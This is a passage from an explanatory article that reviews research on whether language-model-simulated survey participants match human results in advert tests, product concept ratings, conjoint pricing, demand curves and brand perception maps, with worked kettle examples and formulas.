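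All three models did worse on race, gender and ethics. In the GPT-4 data, studies involving race or ethnicity were also more likely to come out in the wrong direction. In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li Ning, one of the three researchers, attributes the models' weaker results to the developers' safeguards, because the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. The same would probably happen with an advert for fair-trade coffee, since people often claim to care about such things more than they do, and a model would probably make that claim for every simulated participant. In experiments about emotions, GPT-4's effects were less likely to match the human ones in size, so it may also misjudge the effects of adverts that aim to make people laugh or cry.

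### Predicting which message works best

Marketers often care more about which of several headlines has the largest effect than about whether a headline has a detectable one. The best evidence on this comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, which compared the sizes of effects instead of using a pass mark. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans in 70 survey experiments and calculated the effect of each treatment from the simulated answers. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, so the predictions account for 72 per cent of the variation (0.85 squared). *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) puts the share at 91 per cent after adjusting for measurement error in the human data.

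The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Its most important check used studies that had not been published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation stayed high for these studies, so the model can't have been repeating results from its training data. Open models also did well.

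In Cui and colleagues' GPT-4 data, the correlation between original and simulated effect sizes was only 0.46. Differences between the human studies may be part of the reason. The 70 survey experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each, so their estimates of human effects were fairly accurate. Journal experiments are usually smaller, and no prediction can correlate highly with noisy results. The survey experiments were also preregistered, so the researchers had committed to their plans in advance and had less room to look for a striking finding.

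GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, combining the two gave better results than using either alone. A marketing team could therefore ask ten colleagues to guess which headline will win and average their guesses with the simulation's prediction.

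The *Nature* paper also includes a harder test, on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is one large experiment that compares many ways of achieving the same goal, such as dozens of messages encouraging vaccination. Correlations were lower there, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. This result is probably closer to what a marketer should expect, because ranking twenty headlines for the same product is harder than telling a strong treatment from a weak one across 70 unrelated experiments.

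### Effects that are too large

GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects in the *Nature* paper, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. Cui and colleagues put the factor at two to three across their three models. Li Ning's explanation is that people are distracted and differ from one another, while repeated calls go to essentially the same model, so its answers vary little within each group and the effect size is inflated.

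Saynova and colleagues varied the temperature and found 12 effect sizes above 4 standard deviations at settings of 0.1 and 0.5, the largest of them 21.6. No effect in the Many Labs project, including those in the original studies, exceeded 2. Raising the temperature usually reduced the effects but also produced more unusable answers. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant effect in one direction into a significant effect in the other.

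The error matters most when a firm uses simulation to plan a human test. Suppose the savings headline has a simulated effect size of 0.4. A test with 100 people per headline would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large. If the real effect is 0.2, the chance falls to 29 per cent, and the firm will probably conclude that a useful headline doesn't work. It would need about 400 people per headline to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real effect.

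Halving every simulated effect isn't a sensible rule of thumb, because the inflation isn't constant. In Cui and colleagues' GPT-4 data, 52 per cent of the human effects lay below the simulated interval and 29 per cent lay above it. Halving the simulated effects would make the errors in the second group worse.

### Social media, health and shopping

*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that simulated participants also had some success at predicting people's reactions on social media.

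The *Nature* paper reports a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts that reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages could still help somebody choose the most harmful one from a list. Advertisers could use the same ability to choose their most persuasive claim, whether or not it is true.

Most of the studies described so far asked people what they thought or intended. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, which makes them a better guide to sales. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tried to predict the results of such experiments. *The AI interviewer* gives their accuracy as about 78 per cent across 276 economics experiments. That accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because if 70 per cent of the published experiments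 had found that the treatment worked, a forecaster who always predicted success would be right 70 per cent of the time.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) ran nine laboratory experiments from operations management on 11 models. The models most often failed to reproduce the experiment on how waiting time affects what consumers buy. Shoppers may take a queue as a sign that a product is good, or they may give up and leave. Larger models did better overall. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model failed on six of the nine experiments, and the largest reproduced seven.

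That is encouraging for newer models, since GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 came out in 2023 and 2024. At 3.6 cents an answer, repeating all 19,447 of Yeykelis and colleagues' simulated interviews on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $700. But the results would be hard to interpret, because a 2026 model's training data may include the 14 papers, and perhaps the list of findings the earlier model got wrong. Some developers now train on such material deliberately. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model trained on 63 studies from the data Cui and colleagues released.

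Even a clean rerun would be limited evidence. Hullman and colleagues call a match in direction and significance a coarse form of validation, and argue that success on one set of experiments gives no statistical guarantee about the next. A kettle maker with unpublished advert tests could learn more from repeating those with simulated participants, because the tests concern its own customers and the results are not in any model's training data.

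## Do they rate new product ideas as consumers do?

Before a company pays for moulds, packaging and a launch, it usually runs a concept test, often by showing a few hundred people a single slide describing the product. The kettle maker might test a folding travel kettle along with thirty other ideas and develop only the few with the highest average purchase intent.

The largest test of simulated participants on this task is the Colgate-Palmolive work mentioned earlier, which Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. All of them work for either Colgate-Palmolive or PyMC Labs. The 57 surveys each covered one hypothetical personal care product for the American market. In total, 9,300 people took part, each in only one survey.

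### Why asking for a number fails

Maier and colleagues first asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for ratings directly. For each real participant, they gave the model the person's age, gender and other known demographic facts, showed it the slide and asked for a whole number from 1 to 5. Both models usually replied 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5. Most people had answered 4 or 5.

The researchers compared the share of people and of simulated participants who answered at or below each point on the scale. They subtracted the widest gap from 1 to get a similarity score, so identical distributions would score 1. For example, if 25 per cent of people and 95 per cent of simulated participants answered 3 or lower, and that was the widest gap, the score would be 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.26 and Gemini 0.39. Prompts that pushed the models towards the top of the scale raised these scores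 slightly, but the models then became worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

### Turning a written answer into a rating

Maier and colleagues call their alternative semantic similarity rating. It works as follows.

1. The model receives a persona and the slide, and replies briefly in its own words to "How likely are you to purchase the product?"
2. An embedding model converts the reply into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
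3. The software does the same for five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, which run from a purchase being unlikely to a purchase being likely. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the reply and each anchor. The closer the cosine is to 1, the closer the meaning.
4. The software converts the five similarities into probabilities.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with six differently worded sets of anchors and averages the results.

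For step 4, let $\gamma_r$ be the reply's similarity to the anchor for rating $r$, and $\gamma_{\min}$ the lowest of the five similarities. The probability of each rating is

$$p(r) = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}.$$

The paper's full formula has two further settings. The first, $\epsilon$, gives some probability to the least similar anchor, which otherwise gets none. The second, $T$, sharpens or flattens the result by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. Maier and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0$ and $T = 1$, which gives the formula above.

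Suppose a persona replies to the folding kettle with "I'd probably buy one for work trips, though £45 is a bit steep." With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Anchor for rating | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 30% |

The average rating is 3.9. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would lie between 17 and 23 per cent and the average would be 3.1. Nearly every reply would then get a similar result, because "very likely to buy" and "very unlikely to buy" are close in meaning compared with most pairs of sentences. With the subtraction, setting $T$ to 0.5 would raise the average from 3.9 to 4.1.

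Maier and colleagues spread each reply over several ratings because "I'd probably buy it" could reasonably count as a 4 or a 5. As a result, even if 400 simulated participants all gave the folding-kettle reply word for word, their ratings would still form a believable mixture of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s. A realistic distribution from this method is therefore weak evidence that the simulated participants differ from one another.

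### Ninety per cent of what?

A firm choosing between ideas needs to know which ones people like more, so Maier and colleagues averaged purchase intent for each of the 57 products and correlated the human averages with the simulated ones.

Even a perfect repeat of the surveys on new people would not give a correlation of 1, because every average depends partly on who happened to take part. To estimate how well people agree with people, the researchers split each survey's participants into two random halves and correlated the 57 averages from one half with the 57 from the other. They repeated this 2,000 times. They also correlated one human half with a simulated sample of the same size. Correlation attainment is the second result as a share of the first:

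$$\rho = \frac{\text{average correlation between people and simulation}}{\text{average correlation between people and people}}.$$

The researchers compared three ways of getting a rating. In the follow-up method, the same model is called a second time to read the written reply and pick a whole number, with some examples to guide it.

| Method | GPT-4o: attainment | GPT-4o: similarity | Gemini: attainment | Gemini: similarity |
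|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct number | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Follow-up rating | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

The 90 per cent compares two correlations: 0.72 between the simulated and human averages, and roughly 0.8 between two halves of the human sample. The simulated averages therefore account for about half of the variation in the human ones (0.72 squared is 0.52). The trade press reported the 90 per cent as accuracy, as in PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90% accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent*.

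A simulation with a correlation of 0.72 would put two randomly chosen products in the same order as the human survey about 76 per cent of the time, if the product averages roughly follow bell curves. A second human sample would do so about 80 per cent of the time, and random guessing 50 per cent. Asking GPT-4o directly for a number gives a correlation of 0.66, which is equivalent to about 73 per cent.

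The human figure isn't a true ceiling either. It compares two noisy averages, whereas a simulation can average repeated calls until its own noise almost disappears. A simulation that knew the true average for every product would correlate at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) with a human half-sample, giving an attainment of about 112 per cent. An attainment of 90 per cent is therefore about 22 points short of perfect, not 10.

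Still, a correlation of 0.72 is useful for screening many ideas cheaply and saving human panels for the best ones, as Maier and colleagues intend. On the same bell-curve assumption, the product people liked best out of 57 would have a more than 80 per cent chance of ranking in the simulated top ten and would almost certainly rank in the top half.

### How much the method adds

Semantic similarity rating clearly improves the distribution of ratings, but its advantage in ranking is less certain. When Maier and colleagues gave GPT-4o a text description instead of the slide, attainment was also 90 per cent if they asked directly for a number, and 83 per cent if they used semantic similarity rating. A firm that only wants a ranking may do just as well with the simpler question, and should try both.

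The researchers also compared the language models with LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning program. They trained it on half of the surveys and tested it on the other half, 300 times with different splits. Its attainment was 65 per cent, against 88 per cent for semantic similarity rating with GPT-4o on the same test. LightGBM had only five demographic facts about each person and the category, price tier and source of each product, not its description. The gap therefore suggests that GPT-4o used what the slide said. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o would beat a program trained on hundreds of past concepts and their full text.

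The 90 per cent figure probably also overstates the method's performance slightly. Maier and colleagues adjusted their anchor statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how well the anchors would work on others. They also chose the two models because they gave the most consistent results in early trials, which included Gemini 2.5 and o3. PyMC Labs has published the code, but the paper shows an invented product, a body wash with mood-changing scents, in place of the company's real concepts, so outsiders can use the method more easily than they can check the result.

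People also liked nearly all the products about equally. Their average ratings of the products centred on 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 according to the paper's main text or 0.2 according to its appendix. The larger figure fits the human correlation of 0.8 better, since a spread of 0.1 between surveys of this size would be mostly sampling noise.

GPT-4o's averages were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.31, because it rated the weaker products lower than people did. Maier and colleagues see this as an advantage, since people tend to be too polite about new ideas and harsher ratings might separate good ideas from bad more clearly. But the simulation could also be exaggerating differences, as models did in the advert experiments. Purchase-intent ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they measure what people say they will do, which may differ from actual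 sales.

### What happened without personas

Maier and colleagues also ran the test with no demographic information in the prompt. The distribution of ratings then matched people's answers better. Gemini's similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and its average rating was about 4, the same as the human average. But its attainment fell from 92 per cent with personas to 50 per cent without them, using the best set of anchors in each case. Averaged over all six sets, as in the main results, attainment without personas was 16 per cent, a raw correlation of 0.14. At that correlation, Gemini would put two products in the right order about 55 per cent of the time.

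A simulated panel could match people's ratings closely and still fail to rank the products, because people's averages were all close to 4. Suppose people rate three kettles 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8. One simulated panel gives all three a 4.0, and another gives them 3.9, 3.5 and 3.1. The first panel's ratings are much closer to the human ones but would be no help in choosing a kettle. The second panel's ratings are too low but put the kettles in the right order.

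Maier and colleagues conclude that a model without a detailed persona likes products in general and makes too little use of the information on the slide. That may be right, but the personas could have helped in a less useful way. Each simulated panel copied the people who took that particular survey. People with money problems reported lower purchase intent, and so did the personas modelled on them. If one survey included more such people, both its human and its simulated average would be lower, whatever the product was. The simulated and human product rankings would then agree partly because the samples differed. A firm could check this by showing every product to the same set of personas, as it would when testing new ideas.

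The youngest and oldest human participants were less keen to buy than the middle-aged ones. GPT-4o's personas showed the same pattern, but Gemini's older personas were as keen as its middle-aged ones. Neither model consistently reproduced differences by gender, region or ethnicity, and Maier and colleagues warn against relying on simulated results for subgroups.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) uses this case to separate two errors that an overall correlation can hide. A panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or its simulated people may give the wrong answers. If a panel has too many young city dwellers, the firm can give them less weight, but reweighting won't help if the panel overstates how much they want the product.

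### Better comments, but whose?

Semantic similarity rating also produces written comments, which read better than those people write. When asked what they liked about a concept, people gave answers such as "It's good" or repeated a line from the slide. Simulated participants mentioned price, side effects and doubts about the science, and one Gemini persona called a product "kinda bougie". In *AI–Human Hybrids for Marketing Research* (Arora, Chakraborty and Nishimura, 2025), human judges likewise rated simulated interview answers about Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving meal with friends, above real ones for depth and insight.

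Detailed comments help a product team only if real customers have the same objections. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested this with 94 Indian women who had recently bought sunscreen. Each woman rated concepts for an Ayurvedic sunscreen at 499 rupees, a dermatologist's formula at 699 and a Korean product at 1,299, and explained her ratings. The researchers sorted the reasons into seven types, such as price and trust in the evidence, and marked whether each counted for or against buying. Adding these reasons to a statistical model that already included facts about the women and the products cut its average error in predicting purchase intent from 0.86 to 0.63 points.

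They then replaced the women's reasons with simulated ones, some of them taken from answers that Google's Gemma 4 wrote for semantic similarity rating. These often made the predictions worse. On 30 difficult cases, a second model predicted each woman's reasons directly. The average error was 1.28 points with her real reasons, 1.76 with none and 2.28 with the predicted ones. The models usually went wrong by repeating the slide's selling points. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, whereas a model might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. This is a small study of one product category, and three concepts are too few to test whether the ratings rank products correctly. But its results are a good reason for firms not to redesign a product around simulated comments alone.

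### Tests on other products

No independent team has yet repeated the Colgate test on a comparable scale, but several have tested parts of it. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested only the conversion of text to ratings, using 69 written answers with a known correct rating. A variant of semantic similarity rating got 67 per cent exactly right and 91 per cent within one point. It got seven of eight right on purchase intent, but only three of nine on how important something was to the writer. In a pilot with 17 answers, replacing stiff anchor statements such as "I am very dissatisfied" with conversational ones raised exact matches from 53 to 82 per cent.

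Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the 69 answers was more accurate than the embedding method, at 87 per cent. Vera Pichardo still prefers the embedding method, arguing that a model shouldn't rate its own text. But the errors had almost the same narrow spread when GPT-4o rated Claude's text as when Claude rated its own, which weakens that argument.

Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions study *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, tested the method on existing brands. They surveyed 461 American soft-drink buyers about four famous brands, including Coca-Cola and Sprite, and four obscure ones, including Moxie and Orangina, then had GPT-4o answer as each buyer. They call the simulated buyers digital twins, but they gave the model only demographic facts about each buyer, so "demographic personas" is a more accurate term.

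The simulated buyers gave the same answers as real ones about 79 per cent of the time when asked which brands they knew, would consider or had bought. That figure needs a baseline, because predicting that everybody picks Coca-Cola and nobody picks Moxie would also be right quite often. The simulated brand ratings were off by an average of 1.2 points on a 7-point scale. They were too favourable, especially for famous brands, and varied too little. An earlier paper by the same team reported ratings that were 1.96 standard deviations too high, according to Tigre and Souto.

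With semantic similarity rating, the Nuremberg ratings varied more, but still less than the human ones, and they remained too favourable. Kaiser and colleagues gave each reply the single rating whose anchors were most similar to it instead of spreading it over the scale, which may partly explain why their distributions looked less human than Colgate's. When asked directly for a number, GPT-4o rated the unknown personal care products in Colgate's study too low and the famous soft drinks in the Nuremberg study too high, so a firm can't correct its ratings by adding a fixed amount.

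Arora and colleagues, who ran the Friendsgiving interviews, also repeated a 2019 survey for a large American food company about a new refrigerated dog food. They used GPT-4 to create 605 simulated participants matched to the original ones. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Large Language Models Perform as Strong Collaborators, Insight Generators* (2024) reports that the simulated averages tended to be high where the human ones were high and low where they were low, but the simulated answers varied too little. *Human-AI Hybrids* (2026) reports that human participants who thought the dog food had healthy ingredients also tended to think it was safe, but the simulated participants did not show this link.

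Including each participant's earlier answers in the prompt for the next question helped with both problems, as did letting the model look up passages from the company's earlier interviews about premium pet food. Both changes are cheap, and most firms that run concept tests will have old interviews to use. The kettle maker, for instance, could add its customers' complaints about earlier models.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), another test outside the United States, put direct questions about instant noodles to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from an unpublished 2010 Korean experiment in which people saw 12 promotions, such as a coupon or free gift with one of three brands. On average, about 95 per cent of people said they would buy some noodles, and four models gave that answer every time. No model predicted the purchase rate for each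 promotion as well as a baseline that used the overall human rate for all 12. For the number of packs, the best model's distributions were more than twice as far from the human ones as the baseline's.

The models were much better at predicting which brand people would choose, and seven of the ten beat the baseline. The best, an open model from the Qwen family, was off by an average of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. Asking the models to reason before answering made their distributions less like people's, so a newer model that reasons for longer won't necessarily simulate consumers more accurately.

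The noodle brands were household names in Korea, and Maier and colleagues suspect that their own method worked because people discuss products like toothpaste at length online. They expect it to fail for categories that the training text says little about. The American Marketing Association's *The Ultimate Research Assistant* (2025), a summary of research by Arora and colleagues, advises against asking a model about information that is new to the world, not just to the company. There is therefore more reason to trust a simulated panel on a slightly better kettle than on a product that nobody has discussed yet.

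## Do their prices and choices match what consumers pay and buy?

After choosing a product idea, a firm has to set a price, which requires more than a ranking of ideas. A simulated panel could correctly rank a folding travel kettle first but overstate what people will pay for it by £15, leaving the firm with unsold stock.

### How choices reveal a price

Researchers use conjoint studies to infer what a single feature is worth to people from their choices between whole products, because most people can't say what it is worth to them.

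Suppose the kettle maker wants to price two features, temperature control and a quiet boil. When a plain kettle and one with temperature control both cost £40, 73 per cent of people choose the one with temperature control. When its price rises to £60 while the plain one stays at £40, people split evenly. Temperature control is therefore worth about £20 to a typical buyer, an amount known as the buyer's willingness to pay.

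A quiet boil wins 62 per cent of choices at equal prices. The usual statistical model, the logit, can turn that figure into pounds as well, because the choices about temperature control have already shown how strongly price puts people off. It gives each kettle a score:

$$U = 1.0\,T + 0.5\,Q - 0.05\,P$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the kettle has temperature control and 0 if it doesn't, $Q$ does the same for the quiet boil, and $P$ is the price in pounds. The chance that someone chooses kettle A over kettle B is

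$$\Pr(A) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A} + e^{U_B}}.$$

In a real study, software finds the three numbers that best fit thousands of choices. Dividing a feature's number by the price number gives the willingness to pay for it, which is £20 for temperature control (1.0 ÷ 0.05) and £10 for the quiet boil. An error in the price number therefore affects every estimate. If simulated shoppers reacted to price half as strongly as people do, the estimated willingness to pay for every feature would double.

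### Toothpaste, laptops and projectors

In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023) ran matching conjoint studies on people and language models. In the prompt, they told the model it was a customer, showed it two products and gave it the option of buying neither.

In an early pilot, answers from an OpenAI model in the GPT-3.5 family implied that customers would pay $3.40 extra for fluoride in toothpaste, close to the $3.27 that an earlier study had found among 401 people. For deodorant, the answers put the value of avoiding aluminium at $0.91, less than half the human figure of $1.97. In slides on the same project, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2024) also report that simulated demand fell as prices rose and depended on the customer's income and past purchases. But the simulated customers showed little sign of valuing each extra unit of a product less than the one before.

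Estimates of how much more the model would pay for toothpaste with fluoride depended on the method. When Brand and colleagues asked it directly, the median answer was $1.00. When they compared demand curves for toothpaste with and without fluoride, they got $1.19. Only the conjoint method came close to the human result, and a firm with no human data would not have known which of the three estimates to trust.

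The main studies compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with five new surveys of about 300 people each, and the gaps were wider. People would pay about $2.60 extra for fluoride in toothpaste, but the simulated customers would pay $8.20 extra. Pancake-flavoured toothpaste would have to cost about $7 less than mint before people chose it as readily, whereas the simulated customers would pay more for it than for mint. The simulated values of laptop memory and storage were reasonable, at 64 to 90 per cent of the human ones. But the simulated customers valued a MacBook less than a Microsoft Surface, which people did not. They also valued a built-in projector at $1,074, about three times the human figure and more than the price of the cheapest laptop in the study.

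The projector estimate used almost 3.5 million simulated answers. A random 1 per cent of them gave almost the same figure, $1,075. The later model GPT-4o gave about $333, very close to the human value.

Brand and colleagues have become more cautious about their simulated estimates. Their October 2025 abstract called the estimates "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies", but the April 2026 version calls them "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and recommends simulation as a supplement to human studies. Practitioners who compared six models with a 523-person pricing study for a grocery brand reached a similar conclusion. The answer in *Can Generative AI Replace Market Research?*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, is "not yet".

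### What fine-tuning on old surveys repairs

Brand and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on people's answers to one survey and tested it on another. Training on 3,600 choices between ordinary toothpastes lowered the value of fluoride to about the human level. It also made the simulated customers dislike pancake and cucumber flavours, which the training data had not mentioned. They wanted a discount of only $2.40 for pancake, where people wanted about $7, but a firm would still have drawn the right conclusion. Training on ordinary laptops likewise corrected the value of the projector.

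The improvement did not carry over to a new type of product. A model trained on laptops gave worse estimates for the brand, storage and memory of tablets than an untrained one did, and its estimate for screen size had the wrong sign. The kettle maker could therefore hope to use an old kettle survey to price a new kettle feature, but not to price a toaster.

Fine-tuning may also save less money than simulation usually does. One study on a fine-tuned model cost $2,600, or roughly $433 after the researchers cut the number of answers and used cheaper batch processing. Most of the $2,600 was probably avoidable, because the extra answers added little. But surveying 300 people for five minutes costs about $429 at the Prolific rate worked out earlier, and the firm also needs the old survey for fine-tuning. *Large Language Models for Market Research*, by contrast, describes a method that pools simulated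 choices with a human sample.

### Rich and poor shoppers

Firms often want to set a price for a particular group of customers. Brand and colleagues added income, sex, race and other facts to the laptop prompts and compared each simulated group with the matching group of real people.

| Household income | Value of 1 GB of memory: people | Simulated | Bought nothing: people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
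| Under $50,000 | $17.80 | −$4.40 | 49% | 95% |
| Over $150,000 | $19.40 | $99.60 | 47% | 34% |

Poorer and richer people gave nearly the same answers, but the simulated groups exaggerated the differences between incomes. The richest simulated customers preferred higher prices, which makes their willingness to pay hard to interpret. The model did get one ordering right, since both people and simulated customers valued a MacBook more as income rose.

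Fine-tuning with income and sex in the prompts had the opposite effect and removed most of the differences between groups. Men valued a MacBook at $50 less than a Surface and women valued it at $249 more, but the fine-tuned model's estimates were $45 more for men and $57 more for women. The human gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since men in a separate sample valued the MacBook at $47 less and women at $165 more. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper on how much money people would accept to give up various goods, found that detail beyond demographics made a model considerably more accurate, though its accuracy still varied between goods and groups.

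### Why a new price changes the shopper

Each of these estimates divides by price, and there is reason to expect models to get price wrong in general. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested 40 grocery products, such as Coca-Cola and Tylenol, at 11 prices from zero to twice the usual price. Among 991 people, demand fell steadily as the price rose. When GPT-4o-mini answered as the shopper, demand rose with price and then fell. This pattern remained when the researchers left out the price of zero, which probably appeared rarely in the model's training text.

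Their explanation runs as follows.

1. In an experiment on people, the shopper exists before the researcher picks a price. She has her own income, memories and local shops, and a random price can't change them.
2. A simulated shopper exists only in the prompt. If the prompt gives a product and a price, the model has to guess everything else.
3. The model learned to guess from text about ordinary markets, where prices are not random. Expensive goods tend to sit beside other expensive goods in expensive shops.
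4. When the researcher changes the price in the prompt, the model's guesses about the rest of the situation change too.
5. The simulated demand curve therefore mixes the effect of the price with the effects of a different shop and a different shopper.

In an invented example, half of kettle shoppers use a supermarket and half a department store. At £30, 40 per cent of supermarket shoppers and 60 per cent of department-store shoppers would buy the kettle; at £60, 10 and 40 per cent would. Doubling the price for everyone would cut the share who buy from 50 to 25 per cent. But a model simulating these shoppers may infer the store from the price, giving an 80 per cent probability to a supermarket at £30 and a 90 per cent probability to a department store at £60. The share who buy would then fall only from 44 to 37 per cent in the simulation, and the firm would conclude that price hardly affects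 sales.

In the notation of causal inference, the firm wants $P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{price}))$, the share who buy when somebody sets the price. The model may instead give $P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price})$, the share who buy where the price happens to be at that level. Gui and Toubia call a prompting method ambiguous if it produces the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. No model, however good, can then answer both correctly.

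To check the guesses directly, they had GPT-4o-mini fill in details the prompt had left out. As the product's price rose, so did the price the shopper supposedly paid last time, the price of a rival brand and the number of days until the product expired. The change in expiry date might help explain the hump, since a shopper could reasonably refuse cheap chicken that is about to expire. This test doesn't measure how much of the error in the demand curve comes from these shifts in the guesses.

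### Remedies and their costs

Adding detail to the prompt can make simulated demand more realistic, but it can also distort it. Gui and Toubia created 500 demographic personas per product and kept them the same at every price, which improved the demand curve without fully correcting it. For Coca-Cola, they also fixed the price of a rival drink at $8.26. Every simulated shopper then bought Coca-Cola at or below that price, and none bought it above. Real shoppers often don't notice what the rival costs, but a model gives weight to a price in its prompt. Psychologists call giving one detail too much weight focalism.

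Adding facts about the shopper also eventually made the simulations less accurate. In another panel that took the same pricing study, simulated purchase rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points with 14 demographic facts in the prompt. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. Adding scores for traits such as loss aversion, financial literacy and attitudes to the environment raised it again, to 19.3 points with 30 facts. Gui and Toubia suspect focalism, in which the model gives too much weight to the details in the prompt. But they added the facts in only one order, so the particular facts may matter more than their number. Either way, a firm needs human answers to know when to stop adding facts.

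Their preferred remedy is to tell the model that the researcher draws the price at random from a stated range and that the customer doesn't know this. Researchers usually hide such details from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Revealing them reduced the error for every OpenAI model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent, depending on the model.

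This costs almost nothing, but the reason it works is less clear than the results suggest. The old prompt told the model it was a customer, while the new one tells it that it is an expert in predicting customers. The new prompt also gives a price range from zero to twice the usual price, so the model can work out the usual price from the midpoint. Any of these changes could have helped. The firm also loses the simulated shopper's first-person comments, which a product team might want.

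Fine-tuning improved accuracy much more. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o-mini on their human data for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, so a model trained on drinks, snacks and refrigerated food had to predict demand for household goods. The table gives the average error in percentage points when training and testing used the same kind of prompt.

| GPT-4o-mini | Experiment hidden | Experiment revealed |
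|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Trained on the pricing survey | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Trained on the survey and Amazon purchase records | 23.3 | 12.0 |

The untrained model with the standard prompt did worse than guessing that 50 per cent of people would buy every product at every price, a guess that can never be off by more than 50 points. Telling the model about the experiment still left an error of about 40 points, too large for any firm to use in setting a price. Training on the Amazon records, which don't include decisions not to buy, seriously harmed the predictions when the prompt didn't say which data came from an experiment. A firm that trains a model on its sales history should therefore label the data from its price experiments.

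Fine-tuning requires a human pricing study on similar products. A firm that has one can also forecast demand for a new product without a language model, by averaging the demand curves of the products in that study. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it predicts demand more accurately than that average.

### Which brands are alike?

Language models do better on questions that don't involve price. Marketers use perceptual maps, charts that place similar brands close together, to identify their competitors. In *Determining the Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Perceptual Analysis*, Li, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used language models' answers to draw such maps for 21 car brands.

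In one version, a model completed sentences such as "The car brand BMW is similar to the car brand" thousands of times, and the researchers counted the brands it named. Ford is famous and comes up often, so raw counts would make it look similar to every brand. The researchers therefore checked whether Ford appeared more often after a sentence about Chevrolet or after one about BMW, which cancels out the effect of its fame. They measured how often two sets of data agreed on such comparisons, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

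GPT-4's ratings of how similar two brands are agreed with people's ratings on 81.5 per cent of comparisons. People's ratings agreed with other people's sentence completions on 81.3 per cent, so GPT-4 matched people about as well as two ways of asking people matched each other. Noah Castelo, one of the researchers, gives a general figure of 75 to 85 per cent in a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

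Li and colleagues also compared the maps with records of car trade-ins, which show what buyers did rather than what they say in surveys. An owner who trades in a BMW for an Audi probably saw the two as alternatives. This test is stronger than most in the field, but cars are a favourable case. People discuss them a lot online, and Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that views of car brands are much the same across demographic groups, so a model doesn't need to imitate anyone in particular. The maps also don't show how many buyers a carmaker would lose by raising its prices.

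### Money now or money later

Many purchases involve paying now for a benefit later, so the appeal of a headline such as "Cuts £30 a year off your electricity bill" depends on how much buyers value future savings. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum up to three years after that. They repeated the questions in 22 languages.

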